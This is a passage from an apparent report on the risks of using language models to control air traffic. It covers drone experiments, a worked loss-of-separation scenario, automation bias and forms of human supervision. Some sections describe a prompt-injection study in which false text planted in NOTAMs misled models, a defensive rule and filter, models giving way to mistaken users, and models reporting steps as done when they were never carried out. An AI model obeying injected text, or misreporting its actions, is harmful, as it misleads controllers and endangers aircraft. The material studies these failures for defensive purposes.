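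For example, a correct action scores 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, before any weighting. If one answer in four is correct, the average is −0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. If all four are wrong, they all equal the average, and the model learns nothing about which action to choose. At the untrained model's accuracy of 27%, this would happen about 28% of the time if the four answers were independent. The researchers also suspect that using only four answers limited GRPO's performance, but their hardware could not handle more.

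On new examples, the model chose the right action 27% of the time before training, 88% after supervised fine-tuning and 53% after GRPO. Random guessing among the three actions would be right 33% of the time. The untrained model's low score may be partly due to a limit of ten tokens per reply, which left it no room to reason.

The 88% is also less impressive than it looks, because the supervised model's recall, or how often it chose an action when that action was needed, was only 66%. The gap suggests that it did well on the most common action and worse on rarer ones. The rarer ones may include slowing down for another drone, which is the most important action to get right.

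The researchers then put ten model-controlled drones into simulated traffic alongside drones that followed the hand-written rules. They ran each of three scenarios ten times. The table gives the average number of near mid-air collisions per run that involved a model-controlled drone, and how many of these also involved a rule-following drone.

| Scenario | Untrained: all / with rule-following drones | Supervised: all / with rule-following drones | GRPO: all / with rule-following drones |
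|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.3 | 1.7 / 0.6 |
| B | 3.4 / 1.6 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 1.7 |
| C | 4.0 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 1.1 | 2.3 / 1.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced near-collisions by between 44% and 71%. GRPO helped less. In scenarios B and C, drones controlled by the GRPO-trained model had slightly more near-collisions with rule-following drones than those controlled by the untrained model. Differences of 0.1 and 0.2 over ten runs could easily be due to chance, but GRPO brought no improvement there. In scenario C, the GRPO-trained model had the fewest near-collisions between two model-controlled drones, at 0.6 per run. It may have learned to coordinate with drones that behave as it does, which is of limited use in airspace shared by several companies.

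Even with the better method, only 52% to 77% of model-controlled drones completed a scenario without a near-collision, depending on the scenario. The counts in the table imply somewhat higher shares, so the two measures are inconsistent unless some drones failed to finish for another reason.

The researchers also did not report how many near-collisions occur when every drone is controlled by the rule program that the model learned to imitate. If the program does as well or better, there is little reason to replace it with a slower imitation that matches it 88% of the time. The researchers call for comparisons with rule-based and other methods.

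### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

A specialised LLM keeps some of its base model's weaknesses. In the drone study, performance could drop if a prompt was worded differently from the training format, and the model could partly return to its earlier behaviour. A routine software update that renamed "distance to the next waypoint" in the prompt might therefore affect how drones avoid each other.

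Fine-tuning did not remove the delay either. With replies limited to ten tokens, the base model needed about 0.2 seconds per drone, and the time grew in proportion to the number of drones. Ten drones would take about two seconds, during which the faster type of drone would travel about 90 metres at its top speed of about 45 metres a second. The short replies also omitted the plain-language explanations that are one of the main reasons for using an LLM. Sharifi and colleagues also list the lack of safety guarantees as a remaining problem.

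More training does not always improve a model. When Xue and colleagues trained GPT-2 to resolve conflicts, its performance got worse after about 20,000 practice runs. A small comparison neural network kept improving until about 100,000 and made fewer unnecessary turns. The researchers think GPT-2 was at a disadvantage partly because it had to turn numbers into text and back. They intend their agents for simulation, training and trying out ideas, not to replace certified controllers.

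An operational version of this design would need an independent program to check each proposal for conflicts and a controller to approve it. Because the checker can block an unsafe turn but not suggest a better one, a model that keeps making bad proposals still takes up the controller's time.

### Letting the LLM decide

In the fourth design, the LLM's instructions go straight to the aircraft without those checks. Abdulhak and colleagues tried this in simulators in 2024, as did Andriuškevičius and Sun. The models in the drone study also controlled simulated traffic this way.

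An unsupervised LLM has all the weaknesses of the other designs, and nobody is in a position to stop its mistakes before they affect an aircraft. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping LLMs outside the control loop. Using a second LLM as a checker offers limited protection because both may have learned the same mistake.

### Purpose-built systems can fail too

A purpose-built system with live data, fixed software and a narrow job can still do that job badly. The fine-tuned drone model had between one and two near-collisions per run, and most of the Icelandic readback checker's alerts were false.

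The rules can be wrong or incomplete. The drone study's rule program checks only the two closest drones ahead, so a third can be on a collision course without affecting the program's choice. A model trained on that program's answers will probably miss the third drone too, and a test scored against the same answers will count this as correct. Engineers can find such faults more easily in purpose-built software, because they can read the rules and repeat a failure, but they still have to look for them.

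### The case for general models

General models have an advantage in unusual situations. Suppose a crew reports a cracked windscreen, asks for an immediate descent and adds that one pilot feels unwell. A conflict solver probably has no rule for that combination, but an LLM trained on many accounts of emergencies could suggest what the controller should ask next. It could also explain its suggestion in ordinary language and answer follow-up questions.

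Unusual situations also have the least test evidence and give the controller the least time to notice a bad suggestion. But the two kinds of software can divide the work. An ordinary program can keep checking for conflicts while the LLM helps with the emergency, because aircraft need the same separation whatever is wrong with the windscreen.

*AirTrafficGen* is probably the best evidence that an off-the-shelf model can handle traffic well. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5 made no mistakes in the paper's basic tests. However, much of this success came from the researchers' simplified description of the airspace, which put the problem in a form that suited the model.

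Chatbots are also attractive because a subscription costs very little compared with the $875 million in Rose's report on SMART, but it includes no connection to radar, independent checker or staff training. Specialising a model can be cheap too. The drone researchers completed their supervised fine-tuning in about six hours on two gaming graphics cards. Showing that the result is safe is likely to cost far more, whichever model an operator starts with.

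The strongest argument for general models is that they are improving rapidly. A system built around a 2024 model would now be well behind, and a current model would probably avoid some of the failures in this section's tests. But an operator can benefit from these improvements without giving a chatbot authority over aircraft. If ordinary software handles the separation rules, data connections and checks, engineers can replace only the model when a newer one passes the same tests, and keep the old one if it fails.

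## How unsupervised use goes wrong

There appears to be no published case of a working controller using a general-purpose chatbot to separate or sequence aircraft, though some may have tried it without telling anyone. Recent news about AI and controllers is mostly about SMART. In *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026), the head of the company building SMART explains how it works. *America Trembles as Transportation Secretary Announces Plans for Air Traffic Controllers* (Wilkins) argues against it, partly because AI has struggled to run an office snack machine. But an AI's performance at running a snack machine or scheduling flights is not much evidence of how well it would give instructions to aircraft. The evidence on unsupervised use therefore comes from tests and from reasoning about how these systems work.

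### From an old position to a loss of separation

Suppose Amsterdam airport lets a chatbot run its arrivals without anyone checking the output. Software converts pilots' calls to text, sends the text to the chatbot with a list of aircraft positions, and speaks the chatbot's replies over the radio.

Two medium airliners are approaching runway 27 at 3,000 feet and 180 knots (3 NM a minute), and they must stay 3 NM apart. Skyline 214 will join the final approach in two minutes, at an angle of 30 degrees. Harbour 31 is already on the final approach, further out.

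1. The list puts Harbour 31 at 23 NM from the runway. That position is a minute old, and the aircraft is now at 20 NM.
2. The chatbot calculates that Skyline 214 will join at 12 NM from the runway, when Harbour 31 should be at 17 NM. A gap of 5 NM is plenty, so it puts Skyline 214 first.
3. It transmits, "Skyline two one four, continue heading three zero zero, cleared ILS approach runway two seven." (An ILS is a radio beam that guides aircraft to the runway.)
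4. The pilot reads this back correctly. A readback checker would raise no alert, because the pilot has repeated exactly what the chatbot transmitted.
5. After about 51 seconds, the aircraft come within 3 NM of each other. When Skyline 214 joins the final approach, Harbour 31 is only 2 NM behind it.
6. Warning software on the ground may sound an alarm, but no controller is there to hear it.

The aircraft are flying at the same speed, so they won't necessarily collide. But if Skyline 214 slows to 140 knots for landing and Harbour 31 stays at 180, the gap will close in three minutes. Harbour 31's crew may notice the aircraft ahead and ask about it. A controller watching the radar would probably have seen the problem before step 3 and turned Skyline 214 to join behind Harbour 31.

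Checking the chatbot's arithmetic or phraseology would not have helped, because both were correct. Researchers have measured several other ways such a chain can begin, some of them in aviation. The points below about outages, unannounced model changes and faults shared between sectors are inferences, because no published test seems to cover them in air traffic control.

### Missing or outdated traffic data

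An LLM works from the text in its context, where an aircraft's position from a minute ago looks just like a current one. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models could tell when to look something up again. The researchers took conversations on subjects ranging from regulations to stock prices and varied the time since the last lookup. People judged whether each example needed a new lookup, and the researchers scored the models on the 3,016 examples with a clear verdict. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% when every message had one.

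Reminding the models that time had passed made little difference, though fine-tuning helped small open models a lot. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tasks involved aircraft. *Words to World* (2026) has newer results from a simulated home where conditions keep changing. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol models did so in 8 each.

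Models can also mistake current information for old. In *AeroCopilotBench*, the test of cockpit emergencies, Qwen3.7-Max interpreted an active electrical fire warning as probably left over from a fire that was already out.

Brooker (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, tested how models handle missing data by asking them to assess airports from NOTAMs, the official notices that tell pilots about closed runways and other hazards. In one set, 95% of the prompts contained no notice for the airport in question, so the right answer to those was that there was no data. Two open models declared the airport normal at least 87% of the time. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so no more than 2% of the time.

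The best current models therefore seem good at recognizing when they have no information about an airport. A single missing aircraft is harder to notice, because a list of 11 aircraft looks as complete as a list of 12. The first sign of the omission might be a call from a pilot whose aircraft is not on the list.

Ordinary software can limit both problems. It can refresh every position before each instruction, block the instruction if any position is more than a few seconds old, and compare the list with a second source.

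### Invented values

An LLM can complete a familiar kind of radio call even when it lacks the data for it. The models tested by Ghazanfari and colleagues, for example, produced made-up weather information. The pilot cannot easily tell when this happens, but a program can check each number against its source.

Models can invent actions as well as numbers. In *AeroCopilotBench*, some models' final summaries listed a step as completed when it had never been carried out. A chatbot running arrivals might similarly report that it had told Harbour 31 to slow down without having done so, and then plan the next landing as if the aircraft were slowing. The record of clearances should therefore come from what the system transmitted, not from the model's summary.

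### A dropped constraint

An LLM can leave out a rule it was given, as GPT-5 did with part of the wake separation rules in the landing problem. It can also misread a critical detail, as several models did with runways in the Singapore radio calls.

Omissions were also the most common type of failure in *AeroCopilotBench*, where 12 models failed 1,604 of 2,628 attempts. In two-thirds of these failures, the model achieved every critical goal, such as restarting an engine, but left other required items undone. The models had no checklist to consult, so some omissions may have come from gaps in knowledge.

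An omitted requirement is hard to spot because the rest of the plan may be good. Suppose a chatbot puts five aircraft in an efficient order but leaves out the 30 seconds a vehicle needs on the runway after the third. Nothing will look wrong until the fourth is close to landing. The best protection is a separate program that checks the plan against its own list of requirements.

### Different answers to the same traffic

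*AeroCopilotBench* gave each model every task three times under identical conditions. In 268 of the 876 combinations of model and task (31%), the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missed in failed attempts were ones the model carried out in another attempt at the same task.

Results on drone missions vary similarly. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had an average success rate of 54.2% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 17.9 percentage points. The test used only five missions, so a large spread is not surprising.

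Average scores can hide this problem, because a pilot acts on one reply rather than on the average. In Ghazanfari and colleagues' study, each model's averages hardly changed between three runs, although the software chose words partly at random.

In the arrival stream, the chatbot would have to reconsider the order as new positions came in. Suppose it puts Skyline 214 first 90% of the time. If it reconsiders every 30 seconds for five minutes and its answers are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will put Harbour 31 first. Crews would then hear contradictory instructions to slow down and then speed up again. Software can prevent this by storing the agreed order outside the model and reopening it only when the traffic has changed enough to justify it.

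### Giving way to a mistaken pilot

Suppose the chatbot clears Skyline 214 to descend to 3,000 feet, and the pilot replies, "We were cleared to two thousand." The pilot may have heard a clearance for another aircraft. The chatbot should repeat the correct altitude, but LLMs tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) traces part of this tendency to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The study covers 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Versions saved before the assistant training rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version saved after it sometimes did.

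When an objection included an alternative answer, most of the trained assistants changed their high-confidence answers as often as their low-confidence ones. Pilots who object usually give an alternative, such as 2,000 feet.

A model that changes its answer when challenged may be correcting a mistake or abandoning a right answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often each happened by asking four small open models multiple-choice questions and then replying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-8B abandoned 13.0% of its right answers and corrected 21.8% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 12.6% and corrected 43.1%, and its accuracy rose by 3.8 points. Radio calls are short, so a model that could not reason before speaking would be closer to the 96-token case.

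Lee also gives a formula for the change in accuracy:

change = (1 − a)c − ak

Here a is the accuracy before the challenge, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. With Qwen3-8B's rates for longer replies, a challenge improves accuracy only if the model was right less than about 77% of the time. A model that was right 98% of the time would lose about 11 percentage points of accuracy at those rates. The real loss would probably be smaller, since better models may change their answers less often when challenged and pilots are more likely to question a wrong instruction than a right one.

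Longer reasoning may not protect a model from a user's wrong suggestion when the user gives a plausible reason for it. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a wrong suggestion with a justification made every model tested less accurate on probability problems, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), claimed authority was the second most effective of five kinds of pressure when first applied to the models.

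Newer models still have this weakness. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic in long conversations. Telling the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight. However, Lee found that telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

None of these studies involved pilots, and the pilot in Ghazanfari and colleagues' test followed a fixed transcript and so never argued. The claim that a chatbot would give way to a pilot on the radio is therefore an inference. Making the chatbot less likely to give way would not solve the problem, because a pilot is right to refuse a heading that leads into a storm. It would be safer for separate software to check the pilot's preferred altitude or heading against the traffic before the chatbot could agree to it.

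### Instructions hidden in text or radio calls

An LLM receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Deliberately exploiting this is called prompt injection.

False information could reach a chatbot through NOTAMs. Each NOTAM has a free-text description and a coded line, which might identify a closed runway. Brooker added false statements to the free text of real FAA notices, for example that a runway had reopened early or that some operators were exempt from a restriction. Brooker left the coded lines correct, so the notices would still have passed the usual format checks.

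Each of seven models received 80 such notices. Without any defence, they passed on the false information in 6% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 40% (GPT-6 Luna) of cases. Brooker then added a rule to the models' instructions that free text cannot override the coded line. The table gives the results for the 40 attacks worded after the rule was final. "Understated" means the model rated the restriction as less serious than the coded line required.

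| Model | Passed on: no rule | Passed on: with rule | Understated: no rule | Understated: with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 | 4 | 14 | 7 |

The rule worked on all five commercial models but only partly on the two open ones. The new instructions also told the models not to report ordinary remarks, and every model then reported problems in fewer of the 60 unaltered notices. The number fell from 60 to 0 for Claude Opus 5.5, but only from 60 to 34 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Brooker ran each test only once and used other LLMs to judge whether a model had passed on false information, so small differences between models mean little.

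Brooker added a second defence, a filter that looked for suspicious phrases and sent the model a message stating whether it had found a conflict. The filter missed all 40 of the newly worded attacks, and Qwen3.8-27B then reported only 11 of them, compared with 23 under the rule alone. The model had probably treated the filter's message as confirmation that there was no conflict. Such a filter should therefore send a message only when it finds a conflict.

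Brooker did not test radio calls. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can speak on a controller's frequency, and speech recognition would turn a false call into text for the chatbot. A pilot could also mislead the chatbot by accident, for example by saying "disregard" to correct a mistake and causing it to cancel someone else's clearance. The strongest protection is to keep facts such as a runway closure in software that no message can change, and to have that software reject any clearance that conflicts with them.

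### Slow or unavailable service

The slowest model that Chang and colleagues tested took an average of about 20 seconds just to interpret a call. Suppose a call that needs an answer arrives every ten seconds at a busy time, and the chatbot takes 20 seconds to answer each one. After ten minutes, it will have answered 30 of 60 calls, and the 30th answer will be five minutes late. An answer that was right when the pilot called will probably be wrong by then.

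The service could process several calls at once to avoid this queue, but it might then generate each reply without taking account of the clearances in the others. It could assign the same level to two pilots who called at the same moment.

A hosted chatbot can also stop answering because of a fault at the supplier, a broken network connection or too many other users. Pilots would hear silence and call again, which would make the frequency busier. Running the model locally removes some of these causes. Having another system or a controller take over when an answer misses a set deadline limits the harm from the rest.

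### A model change without notice

If a supplier replaced a chatbot's model with a newer version, the chatbot might look and sound the same but perform worse. In *AeroCopilotBench*, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 53% of attempts and completed 41% of the tasks three times out of three. The newer GLM-5.2 succeeded in 46% of attempts and completed only 21% of the tasks every time. It also broke a safety rule in 10% of attempts, compared with about 4% for GLM-5.1.

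Switching to a cheaper model from the same company could have a similar effect. Without the protective rule, GPT-6 Luna passed on false information in 32 of Brooker's 80 altered notices, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 10.

After a model is updated, controllers might first notice a problem when it gives an unusual instruction in a situation that the old model handled well. An operator can reduce this risk by using a fixed version and repeating the tests before any change.

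### The same fault in every sector

A mistake by one human controller does not usually cause the same mistake in the next sector, but copies of one model with the same instructions could all fail on the same trigger. If 22 independent systems each failed on one day in 100, they would almost never all fail on the same day, but if the failures came from a fault in a shared model, all 22 could fail together on that one day.

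When one sector is in trouble, neighbouring sectors normally help, for instance by holding aircraft back, but they could not do so if they had the same problem. The American ground stop of 13 November illustrates how far a shared fault can spread, although it had no known link to a language model.

Using models from different suppliers would help only partly, because they can share misconceptions. *AeroCopilotBench* compared the reasons that four models gave for departing from an aircraft's handbook. In four of the 12 types of emergency, at least three of the models gave the same kind of reason, which was plausible in general but wrong for that aircraft. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, succeeded in 40% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 80% on a comparison set. A backup that uses ordinary software instead of another LLM is less likely to have the same fault.

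### Why air traffic has no safe pause

An airliner has to keep moving to stay in the air, so it cannot respond to a fault by stopping, as a railway can stop trains by setting its signals to red. At 180 knots, an airliner covers 3 NM every minute.

In the arrival example, shutting down the chatbot just before step 3 would not have prevented the loss of separation. Skyline 214 was already on heading 300 and, without a new instruction, would have stayed on it and come within 3 NM of Harbour 31 at the same moment.

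Putting aircraft in holding patterns gives more time, but someone still has to assign those circling over the same point to levels at least 1,000 feet apart and bring them down before they run short of fuel. Stopping departures helps only later. A flight from Madrid takes a little over two hours to reach Amsterdam, so aircraft would keep arriving for at least that long after every airport had stopped sending them.

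Whatever takes over from a failed chatbot must keep aircraft apart and land those already on their way, so it needs the instructions the chatbot gave each crew. If the only record of them is in the chatbot's conversation, the replacement may have to ask the pilots one by one. With 12 aircraft and ten seconds for each exchange, that would take two minutes, during which each aircraft would fly another 6 NM.

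## What a supervising controller can catch

Having a controller check the chatbot's instructions could prevent many of the failures of unsupervised use. How well this works depends on how many of the bad instructions the controller notices in time to correct them.

### Less than a minute to intervene

In the Amsterdam example, the chatbot's clearance to Skyline 214, based on an old position for Harbour 31, led to a loss of separation about 51 seconds later. Suppose a controller is now watching. To prevent the loss of separation, the controller has to:

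1. Know where Harbour 31 really is. This takes a picture of the traffic that does not come from the chatbot, because a display based on the same old list would show a comfortable gap.
2. Notice that the clearance does not fit that picture, even though it sounds perfectly routine.
3. Work out an alternative, such as turning Skyline 214 to join behind Harbour 31.
4. Transmit it early enough for the crew to read it back and turn.

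A controller who already knows where Harbour 31 is might take 15 seconds to notice the error, 10 to work out an alternative and 10 to transmit it, and the aircraft might take another 10 to start turning. That leaves six of the 51 seconds, which a phone call from the next sector could easily use up.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person overseeing any AI system needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the means to change it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A controller who spots the mistake with ten seconds left is in that position.

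### How many errors get through

All the figures in this part are invented. Suppose an LLM issues 200 instructions an hour in one sector and 99.9% of them are correct. It then gives one wrong instruction every five hours. If the controller catches 95% of the wrong ones, one gets through every 100 hours. As a formula,

errors getting through per hour = n(1 − p)(1 − c)

where n is the number of instructions an hour, p is the share that are correct, and c is the share of wrong ones that the controller catches.

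At one error per 100 hours in each sector, a provider with 100 such sectors would average one every hour. Many would be harmless, since a wrong heading matters only if it leads towards a hazard. Controllers working without AI also make mistakes, so a fair comparison would need their error rate too.

The formula treats p and c as independent, but in practice they may be linked. A controller who finds two errors an hour has good reason to stay alert, while one who finds an error every 50 hours may stop looking. The table shows what could happen if attention falls as the software improves.

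| Correct instructions | One wrong instruction every | Share caught | One gets through every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30 minutes | 99% | 50 hours |
| 99.9% | 5 hours | 95% | 100 hours |
| 99.99% | 50 hours | 50% | 100 hours |
| 99.999% | 500 hours | 10% | 556 hours |

The software in the third row is ten times as reliable as in the second, but the combination of software and controller is no safer. In the fourth row, the software is so reliable that the combination is safer despite the controller's falling attention. A controller who starts out missing 5% of errors can at worst miss all of them, a 20-fold increase, so larger gains in software reliability will eventually outweigh the loss of attention. But by that point nearly all the safety comes from the software, and the controller adds very little.

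The benefit of a better model also depends on which errors it stops making. Suppose half of the wrong instructions are obvious and the controller catches all of them, while the other half are plausible and the controller catches 90%, for 95% overall. A new model that makes no obvious errors but as many plausible ones gives half as many wrong instructions. One still gets through every 100 hours, because the controller was already catching the obvious ones. This could well happen with LLMs. Newer models are less likely to treat 500 feet as more than 2,000, but they still cannot detect that a position given without a timestamp is a minute old.

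Supervising controllers also reject correct instructions. A controller who wrongly rejects 1% of them will do so twice an hour, and more than nine in ten of all rejections will be mistaken. Most of these mistakes will only waste time, but a controller who repeatedly turns out to be wrong may start deferring to the software.

### Experiments with imperfect aids

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to follow a system's bad advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. Researchers have studied both kinds of error in air traffic control since long before LLMs existed, mostly using software that detects conflicts between aircraft.

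Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a concept in which pilots share decisions about separation. When the conflict aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When the aid was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than with no aid.

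Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found much the same pattern in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance dropped significantly when the aid was imperfect. An aid that missed conflicts seemed to do slightly more harm than one that raised false alarms, although the difference was marginal.

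Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) compared two degrees of automation in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They had 204 students each supervise a simulated sector for three half-hour sessions, typically with about eight aircraft at a time. For half of the students, the software resolved conflicts itself. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same level, and the student had to decide whether those aircraft were in conflict. Both versions failed on the same six of 30 conflicts.

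The two groups resolved about the same share of the conflicts that the software had missed, but the group with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each would get 3 NM closer in that time. The delay is also twice the time the controller had to spare in the Amsterdam example.

Students were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload was higher. Each one-point rise in their own workload rating, on a ten-point scale, lowered the odds by a factor of 1.75. Human checking may therefore be weakest in heavy traffic, where many of the models in *AirTrafficGen* also began to fail. Telling controllers to trust the software less may not help, because students resolved more of the missed conflicts when their trust was higher than usual, although an earlier study by the same group found that rising trust made people slower to respond.

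Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested what happens when people have both kinds of help. Each of their 192 participants experienced one failure. The table shows how many people missed it, compared with the group that had only automatic resolution.

| Help provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
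|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Resolution | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

Far more people missed the conflict when highlighting failed than when fully automatic resolution failed, even though highlighting looks more cautious because a person still makes every decision. Bowden and colleagues think the participants had come to rely on the highlighting to tell them where to look. A second program that flags an LLM's doubtful instructions could have the same effect. It would help while it worked, but the controller might stop examining anything it had not flagged.

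These recent results may not carry over directly to a control room. Qualified controllers would probably do better than people with a few hours' training. But the software in the Griffiths experiment failed on one conflict in five over 90 minutes. Staying alert is harder when a failure comes once in several weeks.

### Learning when not to trust a tool

Working controllers can cope well with unreliable tools. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data for 497 conflict alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded, so they were not relying on it to find conflicts.

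In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) describe how British controllers develop this judgement. They observed two operations rooms and talked with 12 controllers. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another trusted a tool about 90% of the time but knew when to be careful because it had caused problems before. Controllers share such tips with colleagues. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an imperfect tool can be useful if controllers can recognise where it goes wrong.

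Controllers will find it harder to learn where an LLM tends to fail. If an ordinary conflict detector handles climbing aircraft badly, it will probably do so every day, and controllers can learn to double-check those aircraft. An LLM's mistakes are less regular, and after a change of model, controllers may not know which weaknesses remain.

### Checking advice from a language model

No published experiment appears to have measured how many of an LLM's bad instructions controllers catch. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker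 or absent.

That is encouraging because controllers are experts with good reason to check, although the expert controllers Metzger and Parasuraman tested still performed worse with a faulty aid.

LLMs may also be more persuasive than older tools. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that LLMs' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible, and cites earlier research showing that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about. The San Francisco test showed that an LLM's radio calls can sound right even when the instruction is wrong.

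*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI that they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to give these people meaningful help. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues argue that in fast-moving situations, explanations from an AI system mainly help people understand it better for next time. A controller with 15 seconds to judge a clearance would probably get more from seeing the predicted distance between the aircraft than from reading a paragraph of reasons.

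### Loss of skill and sudden takeover

A supervisor needs the same skills as a controller but gets less practice at them. In an earlier experiment (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024, *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*), people were tested on detecting conflicts by hand and then supervised software that did it. Those with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately when the software failed, though much of the variation between people had other causes. If years of approving an LLM's suggestions erode that skill, the human backup will weaken as the provider comes to depend on it more. Regularly working traffic by hand would presumably help, but it would use some of the staff time that the software was meant to save.

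Taking over a whole sector is harder than correcting one instruction. When one controller relieves another, the first explains the traffic and what each crew has agreed to do. If an LLM suddenly fails, the supervisor gets no such briefing and may not remember many of the LLM's clearances they approved. Gaube and colleagues note that a handover is safe only if the person taking over already understands the situation. The participants in Griffiths' 2025 experiment had to keep accepting aircraft into the sector and handing them on, so they had a reason to look at each one. A controller who only watches has less to do and may find it harder to keep track of the traffic.

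### The last defences

Two kinds of warning system may still prevent a collision if the controller misses the error. A short-term conflict alert on the ground projects each aircraft's recent path a short way ahead and warns the controller if two are about to come too close. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on board exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, issues an instruction to the crew to climb or descend.

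The ground alerts vary widely in quality. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West African upper airspace that raised 315 alerts in 11 months, 313 of which experts judged false. Even a correct alert can come too late. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that warnings appeared on controllers' screens at least 20 seconds before the Washington collision of January 2025, which killed 67 people.

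TCAS does not depend on the controller, but it stops giving climb and descend commands below roughly 1,000 feet above the ground. On a normal approach, an aircraft reaches that height about 3 NM from the runway, so this protection is missing where a sequencing error leaves the least room.

ICAO's manual requires controllers to separate aircraft that carry TCAS exactly as they would separate aircraft without it. One reason is that TCAS is meant only to prevent collisions, not to maintain 5 NM or 1,000 feet. Another is that relying on a safety net uses up the protection it provides. Suppose the warning systems stop 90% of the collisions that would otherwise happen. If a provider therefore accepts ten times as many errors from an LLM, there will be as many collisions as there would have been with the original number of errors and no warning systems, and crews will have to make far more emergency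 manoeuvres.

An LLM could also give instructions that conflict with TCAS commands. In 2002, a controller told the crew of an airliner over Überlingen in Germany to descend while their TCAS was commanding a climb. The crew followed the controller, and the aircraft collided with a cargo jet whose own TCAS had commanded a descent. Controllers must now stop giving instructions to an aircraft once its crew reports a TCAS command, until the crew reports that the conflict is over. An ordinary program should enforce this rule by blocking the LLM's transmissions to that aircraft.

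### Approval, veto or monitoring

Supervision can take several forms, and the difference that matters most is what happens when the controller does nothing.

| Form of supervision | If the controller does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each instruction | The software transmits nothing | Takes time and can become a habit |
| Veto within a time limit | The instruction goes out when time runs out | Treats a busy controller as one who agrees |
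| Monitor only | The instruction has already gone out | A correction needs a second call |

Requiring the controller to approve each instruction gives them the best chance to stop a mistake before a pilot hears it. Pham and colleagues say that the controller must be able to accept, reject or modify a suggestion. But at 200 instructions an hour, a new one arrives every 18 seconds, and checking each for ten seconds would take 33 minutes of every hour, on top of the controller's other work. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. A controller under that pressure may approve instructions after barely reading them. Withholding approval can also be unsafe, because an aircraft that needs to turn keeps flying straight until it receives the instruction.

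A veto saves time but depends on the controller checking every instruction before the time limit. Using the earlier invented figures, suppose the controller is too busy to check 20% of instructions and catches 95% of the errors in the rest. The controller then catches 76% of all errors instead of 95%, and a wrong instruction gets through about every 21 hours instead of every 100.

A controller who only monitors has to notice the mistake, contact a crew already carrying it out, and persuade them to do something else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a more distant form of oversight, in which people set objectives and review overall results. This can cover many decisions but reveals harm to individuals late. It may be reasonable for checking whether a flow-management tool saves fuel over a season, but it cannot prevent a bad landing clearance.

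### What providers and controllers want

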